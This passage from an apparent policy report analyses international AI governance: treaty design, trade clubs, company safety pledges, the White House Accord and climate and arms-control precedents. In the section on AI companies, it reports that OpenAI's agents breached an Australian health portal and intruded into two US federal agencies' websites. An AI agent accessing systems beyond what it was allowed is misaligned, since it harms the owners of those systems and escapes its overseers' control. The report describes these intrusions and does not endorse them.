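The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, has had less effect. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has reduced its arsenal because of the treaty. Supporters hope it will slowly make the weapons less acceptable, but it cannot disarm states that do not join.

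A ban on building superintelligence that lacked the United States and China would probably resemble the nuclear treaty. Bans on particular uses of AI could fare more like the landmine treaty, because many armies and police forces would have something to give up. Some middle powers have an advantage over the states that banned nuclear weapons because they make parts of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could seriously harm the American and Chinese AI industries by withholding supplies together, but all four depend on the United States for their security and would be reluctant to use that power against it.

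### What a club for AI could offer

The certification scheme mentioned earlier is the most detailed plan for such a club. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to run it, modelled partly on ICAO. To qualify, a country might have to license models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign officials would see fewer secrets. The scheme would not cover military AI.

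Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to export advanced chips and models to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making this refusal a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish rule-breakers because each waits for another to take on the burden. Under this design, they would already have written the penalty into law and would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it.

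Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger version would be harder to start and could unravel if a key country left. In the worked example, 13 of the 20 equal members would have to leave before the rest wanted to follow. If one country bought as much as 13 others, its departure alone could make the rest want to leave.

The import rule also has the problem Barrett found with carbon. Companies increasingly use AI to design cars, write software and run factories, and a customs officer cannot tell which model was used to make a shipment of brake pads. A rule limited to AI models, AI services and chips would be easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on countries that mainly sell other things.

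President Macron of France revived the idea in November 2026. In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados, he argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. France could not impose this condition alone, because the EU sets the rules for its single market. If the EU adopted it, American developers would risk losing access to a large market. But a company can agree to principles without changing much, so the condition would need to cover what developers do, such as submitting models for independent tests.

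Market access would put much less pressure on the two leading powers. American AI companies do little business in China, and Washington already restricts what Chinese companies can buy, so neither government could make many new threats. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to offer Beijing, but they would help China develop the systems that the agreement was meant to limit, unless they went to monitored data centres or could run models but not train them.

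Access to the best models could attract other governments, if they trusted it to last. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), Macron warned that American companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry as insurance. A written guarantee that no single government could suspend would be worth much more to an ally than today's access, which Washington can cut off when it chooses.

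Ho and colleagues propose the Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, with the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel as one precedent. They speculate that such access could persuade states to join a system of rules. They also warn that many useful systems could do harm, and that a model is of little help to a poorer country without reliable electricity, internet connections or trained staff. Letting members use a model in a supervised data centre, without giving them its weights, would reduce the risk of harm. Building the infrastructure and training staff would take years of investment.

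### Exclusion and retaliation

Countries that a club shuts out may form one of their own. Suppose that in the worked example every state outside the agreement belongs to a rival club, which offers the same 0.2 per member and requires no restraint. The agreement then becomes a state's better choice only from its 15th member on, instead of its eighth. China's offers of shared AI platforms to developing countries could have this effect, even if Beijing does not intend it. Europe has begun to hedge as well. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) reports that distrust of American dominance was growing there even before the dispute over Anthropic's models, and that the European Commission had just presented a package on technological sovereignty.

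Founders can reduce this risk by keeping membership open to any state that meets the standard, including China, and by starting with rewards. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds, in a model of climate cooperation, that the best policy is to use only rewards while few cooperate and switch to punishment once enough do. This fits the worked example, where the fourth to seventh members need compensation and later ones need only a reason not to be left out. But if the standard's real purpose is to keep one country behind, open membership will not persuade that country to join.

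Excluded countries can also retaliate. In 2012 the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply, and the EU then limited the charge to flights within Europe. AI rules could provoke a stronger reaction. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he believed discriminated against American technology companies.

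Large markets have sometimes won such contests. When the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against it, and the EU prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett uses the case to show that a believable threat can work without being carried out. It helped that the EU was acting under rules the United States had accepted. Steel was a much smaller matter than AI is now, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

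An AI club might break WTO rules, which generally forbid members to discriminate among one another. Barrett thought in 2000 that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions probably broke these rules, but no country had complained. States are less likely to challenge a penalty when nearly all of them belong to the agreement that imposes it, so the legal risk is greatest at the start, when the club is small.

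A small state with no AI developers might lose access to chips merely because it could not afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues would let such states ask the international organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would cost less than building an agency. They would also reserve influence for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for advanced nuclear states, while keeping board seats for others. Poorer governments could care as much about how seats are divided as about the technology on offer, because the board would decide what a member must do to keep its certificate.

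## What makes AI companies accept or resist common rules

If governments agreed to limit advanced AI, private companies would have to do most of the limiting. Governments also depend on companies for information, because developers run many of the tests on their own models and are often the first to learn that something has gone wrong. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its agent had breached the Australian health portal, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Companies sometimes miss incidents themselves. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had intruded into the websites of two US federal agencies until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions.

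Politicians also ask companies for advice on the rules. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham told British MPs he had talked with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about what governments should do about AI. Companies that dislike the resulting rules can lobby against them. American businesses and interest groups of all kinds reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that they spend this money mostly to get rules that suit them, since few companies want no rules at all.

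### Why a company may want a rule it would not follow alone

Suppose a company is deciding whether to delay its next model by six weeks to improve safety. In this illustrative example, the delay postpones revenue worth 3 and reduces the company's expected losses from accidents by 5. If its rival does not delay, the company also loses customers worth 10. Delaying alone costs it 8, but if both companies delay, it gains 2. The company would refuse to delay alone but could sincerely campaign for a law requiring both to delay. A voluntary pact would be fragile, because the two companies are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the racing states.

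In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write that pausing work on the company's most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". They add that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, also cites competitive pressure on both companies and countries.

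Restraint can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices when candidates told them so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and it probably applies best to practices that require little time or money, since few companies would give up months of progress to attract better applicants.

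Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to agree on limits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a pact to slow development as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Companies would also have to protect their trade secrets, agree on who is liable for harm, and consider their directors' duties to shareholders. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid much of the competition problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

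### Why critics see the same request as a way to keep rivals out

Suppose a rule makes nobody safer, costs a large company 2, and stops a start-up from taking business worth 4 from it. The company again gains 2 by supporting the rule. Its support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking a cartel and "regulatory capture", meaning control over the officials who are supposed to regulate him. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which supports Sacks, argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits but start-ups cannot. The arithmetic is plausible, since a $10 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% at one with $20 million.

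The rules Anthropic proposed would not affect a company that small. Its framework of June 2026 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability. In his November essay, he said companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed every AI regulation. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to propose either those thresholds or that liability.

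The choice of evaluators is harder to defend. Amodei suggested METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that some of METR's funding came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found that organisation, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Amodei's sister, is president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company for that much money has a reason to be lenient, though these links do not show that anyone has hidden a problem. The obvious remedy is for a government to choose the evaluators and for all developers to share the cost.

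A rule can be necessary for safety and also help the company that proposes it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic wants to slow a race that it is winning.

### What companies have promised so far

The table compares eight texts, starting with the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It separates what a company does immediately from what it would do only if others did the same.

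| Text | Done at once | Dependent on others | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety policy; do not build or release a model above the company's own risk limit | Nothing on paper | Mainly the company |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks | Nothing, since EU law also covers rivals | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | Publish safety plans and risk reports | Pausing, unless Anthropic has a significant lead | Mainly Anthropic |
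| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing | Tools for slowing development | Nobody named |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Admit outside evaluators to Anthropic | Common limits on the pace of progress | The evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | Shared standards, still to be written | An auditor who reports to the company's board |
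| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Delay one model; try out a 14-day wait | A legal wait of 60–90 days; power for officials to block models | Evaluators now, officials or licensed testers under the proposed law |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, November 2026 | Publish a measure of OpenAI's progress | Shared capability thresholds | Nobody named |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. The group included Meta, Nvidia and several Chinese developers. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a policy by March 2025. The strongest promise was not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below a limit the company had chosen itself. No outside body could penalise a company for breaking this promise.

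Such policies were meant to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written before he joined Anthropic, compared them to early versions of a product that companies would release, test and improve. He suggested judging companies partly by how often they revised their policies. By that standard, revising them was acceptable in itself, but two of the most important revisions of the next two years weakened the promise to hold back. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

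Both changes fit the example of the six-week delay. A company can wait without losing many customers if it has a large lead, but not if its rivals are level with it. The companies' original policies promised restraint regardless of what rivals did, and competition made that promise harder to keep just as the models were becoming more dangerous.

The EU's code of practice is backed by the AI Act, which imposes duties on every provider of general-purpose models in the EU. Signing the code is a simple way for companies to show that they comply. More than two dozen had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list.

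Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act, so the signatories did not take on a burden that their main rival could avoid. Signing also had a benefit, since the AI Office has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show compliance in their own way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the eight texts, only the code is tied to a public regulator with such powers.

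### What six rivals could sign together

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

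Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The auditors' task is also narrow. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that worked as designed could pass.

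That probably explains why six competitors could sign it. None of them has to wait for a regulator's permission, reveal secrets to a rival or stop a training run. But all six agreed in writing that outsiders should examine their safeguards, and that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. A government that wanted mandatory audits could cite that agreement.

### From a general request to specific limits

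In their letter, the employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of concern in the industry than of support for any particular rule.

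In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei turned this general request into three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman made the same commitment on evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that speeds up the development of its own successors inside a company.

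Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies still have intellectual property to protect. Even a company that volunteers for inspection faces the same conflict between openness and secrecy as a state does in arms control.

According to Amodei's second essay, Anthropic is testing a 14-day period on its own: after training a new leading model, it will not use that model for research to make the next one more capable, though it can still use it for safety work. The law he proposes would require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance, roughly four to six times as long, and officials could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed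 the main training of its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and related work.

These steps require some sacrifice from Anthropic, which makes its request for a common rule more believable. But they are easy to reverse, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the delay hurts the company, because smaller research projects are continuing.

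OpenAI's proposal depends more on agreement among companies. Developers would set limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would cross each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower number means a better model. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

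Companies could exploit weaknesses in the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer could therefore stay within a threshold while its system became much more capable. OpenAI's figures also come from its own internal code, so others cannot verify them. The essay does not specify the first threshold, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

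The industry may set up its own body to check AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" since July, according to Görgen, and aim to start it by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. OpenAI's handling of the Australian breach suggests that companies should not decide this alone.

### Why Meta and Nvidia have less to gain

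Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment on the employees' letter, even though its chief scientist had signed it. Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the White House Accord. This and Meta's refusal to sign the EU code suggest that Meta accepts controls it runs itself more readily than detailed rules written by others.

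Meta publishes the weights of some of its models, so anyone can download and run them. If officials could order a dangerous model off the market, as Anthropic proposes, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply within hours. Meta could not recall copies already downloaded, so it would need to be much surer that a model was safe before releasing it. Townhall estimates that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. A rule that slowed only the leaders would help Meta catch up, but one that also restricted open release could remove an important part of its strategy.

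Nvidia earns most of its money from the chips that other companies use to train and run AI, so a slowdown could reduce its sales even if it made AI safer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei of Anthropic says about AI, and argued that AI is safer when developed in the open. Nvidia has also campaigned against American limits on chip exports to China, which Amodei wants to tighten.

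Nvidia's cooperation matters especially for verification, because governments that wanted chips to report their location or block certain uses would need its engineers. In August 2025 the company publicly opposed building kill switches and back doors into chips, arguing that attackers could exploit them. Security experts have long made the same objection to back doors in general, so the argument isn't only commercial. A few months later Nvidia said it had developed software that could verify a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it, so a government trying to catch smugglers could not rely on it. The White House Accord, which Nvidia signed, covers how companies control their models and leaves these questions about chips open.

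### What company support is worth to a government

Support from leading companies makes it easier for a government to defend an agreement at home. A senator who fears that limits would ruin American AI companies may reconsider if some of those companies ask for them. The day after dining with Trump in September, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Companies can also supply what negotiators would otherwise have to develop, such as trained evaluators and a common way to measure progress.

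AI company leaders' support for slowing down has not yet persuaded the governments that would have to sign an agreement. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed a slower pace in September, but Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the idea, Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed an accord that created no new legal duties. Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from competition law also met resistance from lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

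Companies' support for common rules may even put off rival governments, as Amodei's call for a slowdown did in Beijing. The makers of ozone-destroying chemicals were more useful allies because they had substitutes to sell, whereas AI developers have nothing comparable to sell in place of faster progress.

Voluntary promises also cannot replace national law. A government that joined a treaty and relied on its companies' safety policies to comply could be in breach as soon as one company changed its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its foreign partners would want a law that applied to Meta and xAI as well as to the companies that had asked for one.

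## The trade-off between strong obligations and wide membership

A treaty that made every member pass laws binding its own AI developers would be harder to join than a declaration of principles. Negotiators therefore often have to choose between strong obligations and wide membership.

Suppose ten states carry out all the world's dangerous AI development, and an agreement requires each member to cut its own dangerous development by the same percentage. One state will accept a cut of at most 10%, another 20%, and so on up to 100%. The table shows how much of the world's dangerous development would stop for each required cut. In the third column, the ten states have equal shares of that development. In the last column, two states have 40% each, and one will accept a cut of at most 30%, the other at most 40%.

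| Required cut | States that join | World reduction, equal shares | World reduction, two dominant states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 8 | 24% | 28.5% |
| 40% | 7 | 28% | 22% |
| 50% | 6 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 4 | 28% | 7% |

When states have equal shares, requiring a 50% cut is worthwhile even if four states stay out. When two states dominate, the same requirement drives both away, and the agreement achieves less than one requiring only a 10% cut. Advanced AI is closer to the second case, so the most useful agreement is probably the strongest one that the more reluctant of the two leading powers will accept.

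The example assumes that each state considers only its own burden, but governments also care about what an agreement requires of their rivals. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution, the US Senate objected to a climate treaty that demanded too little of developing countries, so stricter terms for those countries might have won American votes. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that would hold back if its rival did may prefer a strict agreement to a loose one, since a loose one gives it little confidence that the rival will hold back. Demanding more of states tends to reduce membership when they bear the extra burden themselves and the benefit goes to everyone.

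### Why good compliance can be misleading

States keep most of their treaty commitments, usually without any threat of punishment. In the 1990s some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They blamed most violations on vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended consultation, technical help and more openness.

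In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that a high compliance rate may mean only that the treaties required little, because governments choose which treaties to write and avoid those they expect to break. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces.

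The argument rests on a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Both gain if both lower their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only punishment for cheating is that the other country returns to high tariffs for a time.

In the model, a benefit is worth 95% of what it would be worth one period earlier. A state that cheats therefore loses about 1.85 units (0.95 + 0.90) if it is denied one unit of benefit in each of the next two periods, and 19 units if it is denied one in every later period. The two-period punishment is enough to support a 5% tariff cut in the model, but even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%, so no treaty requiring a deeper cut can last. The limit could be tighter for AI, because if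 a state gained a decisive lead by cheating, others might never be able to punish it.

The history of arms control partly supports the argument. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement of 1979, let the two countries' nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%, roughly what they were planning anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required bigger changes, and countries cheated more; one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, cut warheads by about 40% without any special means of punishing violations. It is an uncertain counterexample because, as Downs and colleagues point out, the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty.

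Oil tankers provide a clearer test because the rules changed while the problem stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The new rule cost owners more, yet nearly all of them obeyed it. Officials could see whether a ship had the equipment and could detain it in port if it did not, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. A stronger obligation can work better than a weaker one if it is easier to check and violations are expensive. For AI, this is an argument for rules about chips and data centres over promises about how developers will behave.

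Downs and colleagues think that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They also write that they "do not know" whether governments must choose between solving a problem thoroughly and including many states, though they suspect that governments sometimes must.

### When governments prefer soft commitments

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) explains why governments often choose weaker commitments even when stronger ones are available. The paper defines hard law as agreements that are binding and precise and that give a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret and apply them. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects.

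Hard law makes promises more believable, which matters most when cheating is tempting and hard to detect. It also takes longer to negotiate and limits a government's freedom on matters it may regard as its own business. Soft law suits governments that are unsure how an agreement will affect them, because they can learn from experience before committing further. It also helps states with different interests or unequal power compromise.

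Governments cannot predict what AI will do and consider it vital to national security, so they have strong reasons to keep their commitments soft. But they could also be very tempted to cheat, and the cheating could be hard to detect, which is when soft commitments are least reliable. A treaty could address this by making some parts binding and others not. For example, it could set a precise duty to report large training runs but leave the limits on those runs in a non-binding annex until evaluators have better tests.

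### What treaties have achieved

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a review whose title states its main finding. The review identified 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects among 24,096 records from 11 databases, then pooled results from the 82 better-quality studies.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement showed potential to make such treaties more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief on the review, also advises only that enforcement "could" help. Enforcement may include fairly mild measures, since the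 protocol for a closely related review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, counts "naming and shaming" along with fines and legal penalties.

The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing norms and expectations, and less through slow legal processes. This gives some support to soft agreements, which can also change expectations, though it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement.

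There are more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of only a tiny, unrepresentative fraction. The main purpose of an AI treaty would be to prevent a catastrophe, and treaties that prevent rare disasters are especially hard to evaluate because nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen. The enforcement result also has the selection problem that Downs and colleagues identified. States may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. A treaty can also be useful without fully achieving its aim. The review is good evidence against assuming that a signed treaty will work, but weaker evidence about which design would work for AI.

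### The climate agreements

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. Developed countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and all members agreed to report what they emitted. The US Senate approved the convention within months, and it eventually had 198 parties. By 2000, US emissions were roughly 14% above their 1990 level.

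The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 imposed stronger obligations on fewer states. It set a binding emissions limit for each developed country for 2008–2012, which together would bring their emissions about 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. Without the United States, the limits covered less than a quarter of world emissions.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first round had met their targets, nine of them only by using credits bought from abroad. As a group they cut emissions far more than required, but mostly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed before the protocol existed. Canada was heading well above its limit and withdrew. The penalty for missing a target was a stricter target in the next period, so a country could avoid it by leaving. Governments agreed on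 a second set of limits for 2013–2020, covering about 15% of world emissions at most. They took effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement gave up common binding targets to get more countries to join. Each country chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but international law does not require it to meet the target. A committee can offer help and advice but cannot punish countries. By 2025 the agreement had 195 parties and covered nearly all greenhouse gas emissions.

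| Agreement | Share of world emissions under limits or targets | Who sets them | Penalty for missing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 convention | None under binding limits | Negotiators, as an aim for developed countries | None |
| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | Less than a quarter | Negotiators | A stricter limit in the next period |
| Kyoto, 2013–2020 | About 15% at most | Negotiators | A stricter limit in the next period |
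| Paris | Nearly all until the United States left in 2026 | Each country | None |

The results so far are mixed. World emissions in 2019 were about 54% higher than in 1990, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if governments kept all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under current policies. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the projection was 3–3.5°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for some of the improvement, and governments' pledges probably helped create the market that made them cheaper, so the agreement's effect is hard to isolate. Only about a dozen countries met the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets.

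Wide membership has not been secure either. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention as well as the Paris Agreement, even though neither forced it to reduce emissions. Weak obligations may not be enough to keep a government in an agreement whose purpose it rejects.

### Three routes to a deep and wide agreement

**Agreements can start with many members and weak obligations, then add stronger ones.** A framework convention sets out general principles and establishes regular meetings and a secretariat. Members negotiate detailed obligations later in protocols, which each state can join or refuse. In 1979, European and North American countries on both sides of the Cold War adopted a framework convention on air pollution. It had no emission limits but supported a shared monitoring network. They have since added eight protocols. One in 1985 required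 a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, and another in 1994 set different limits for each country based on the damage pollution was doing. Some countries would have made the earlier cuts anyway, but the monitoring made stricter and better-targeted limits possible.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, examines a framework convention for AI as an alternative to a series of unconnected agreements on single issues. States could agree on a common structure while they still disagreed about the risks, then add protocols on matters such as testing or military use as they learned more.

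The weakness of a framework convention is that governments can join it and ignore its later protocols. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 has more than 180 parties, but fewer than half of them have joined its protocol on illegal trade. That protocol took until 2012 to negotiate and until 2018 to enter into force, as *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* found no evidence that the convention had sped up the worldwide fall in smoking, although some measures it recommends, such as higher taxes, do reduce smoking. Each protocol to an AI convention would need new signatures and, in many countries, another domestic vote, unless the convention let a large majority of members tighten technical limits.

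**One option is to start with a few states and strict rules, then admit more states.** Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, and its successor, the European Union, now has 27 members. Applicants have to adopt existing EU law before they join, so less committed countries did not get to weaken the early rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that admitting states in stages can produce deeper cooperation than starting with everyone. The EU could also offer applicants a large market, and it strengthened its court's powers as it integrated further.

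For AI, whether starting with a small group and strong obligations would work depends on who joins first. A group of American allies could develop strict tests and inspections, but these would not bind Chinese developers. The United States and China alone might be enough to begin with. Other countries might then resent rules they had not helped to write, and some could build dangerous systems themselves as training became cheaper.

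**Governments can agree now on limits that apply only after a trigger.** If the trigger depends on a political judgment, every party can dispute whether it has been met. Before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, the EU promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and offered 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never decided that they had, so the higher target never took effect.

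The proposed conditional AI treaty, which a later section examines, would impose limits only once a measure of danger reached a set level. States can agree to this more easily because the losses seem remote. Suppose a state would lose 50 under the limits and thinks there is a 20% chance they will take effect. Its expected loss is 10, so it will sign for any benefit worth more than that. If the trigger is reached, though, the state faces the full loss of 50, and by then it may be close to winning the AI race. Governments would need to have the laws, inspectors and chip controls ready beforehand, and to let somebody other than the leading developers decide when the trigger had been reached.

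### What the Council of Europe gave up for signatures

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and requires countries that join to make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which reconstructs the negotiations partly from interviews with participants, reports that the European Commission and many EU governments considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexible terms.

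| Subject | Stronger option | Who resisted it | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Apply the treaty to them unless a state opts out | United States, Canada, Japan and United Kingdom | Each state must address the risks from companies but chooses how |
| National security | Include it | The EU and other states | Excluded |
| Research and development | Detailed duties from the design stage | Most governments | General duties, with the means left to each state |

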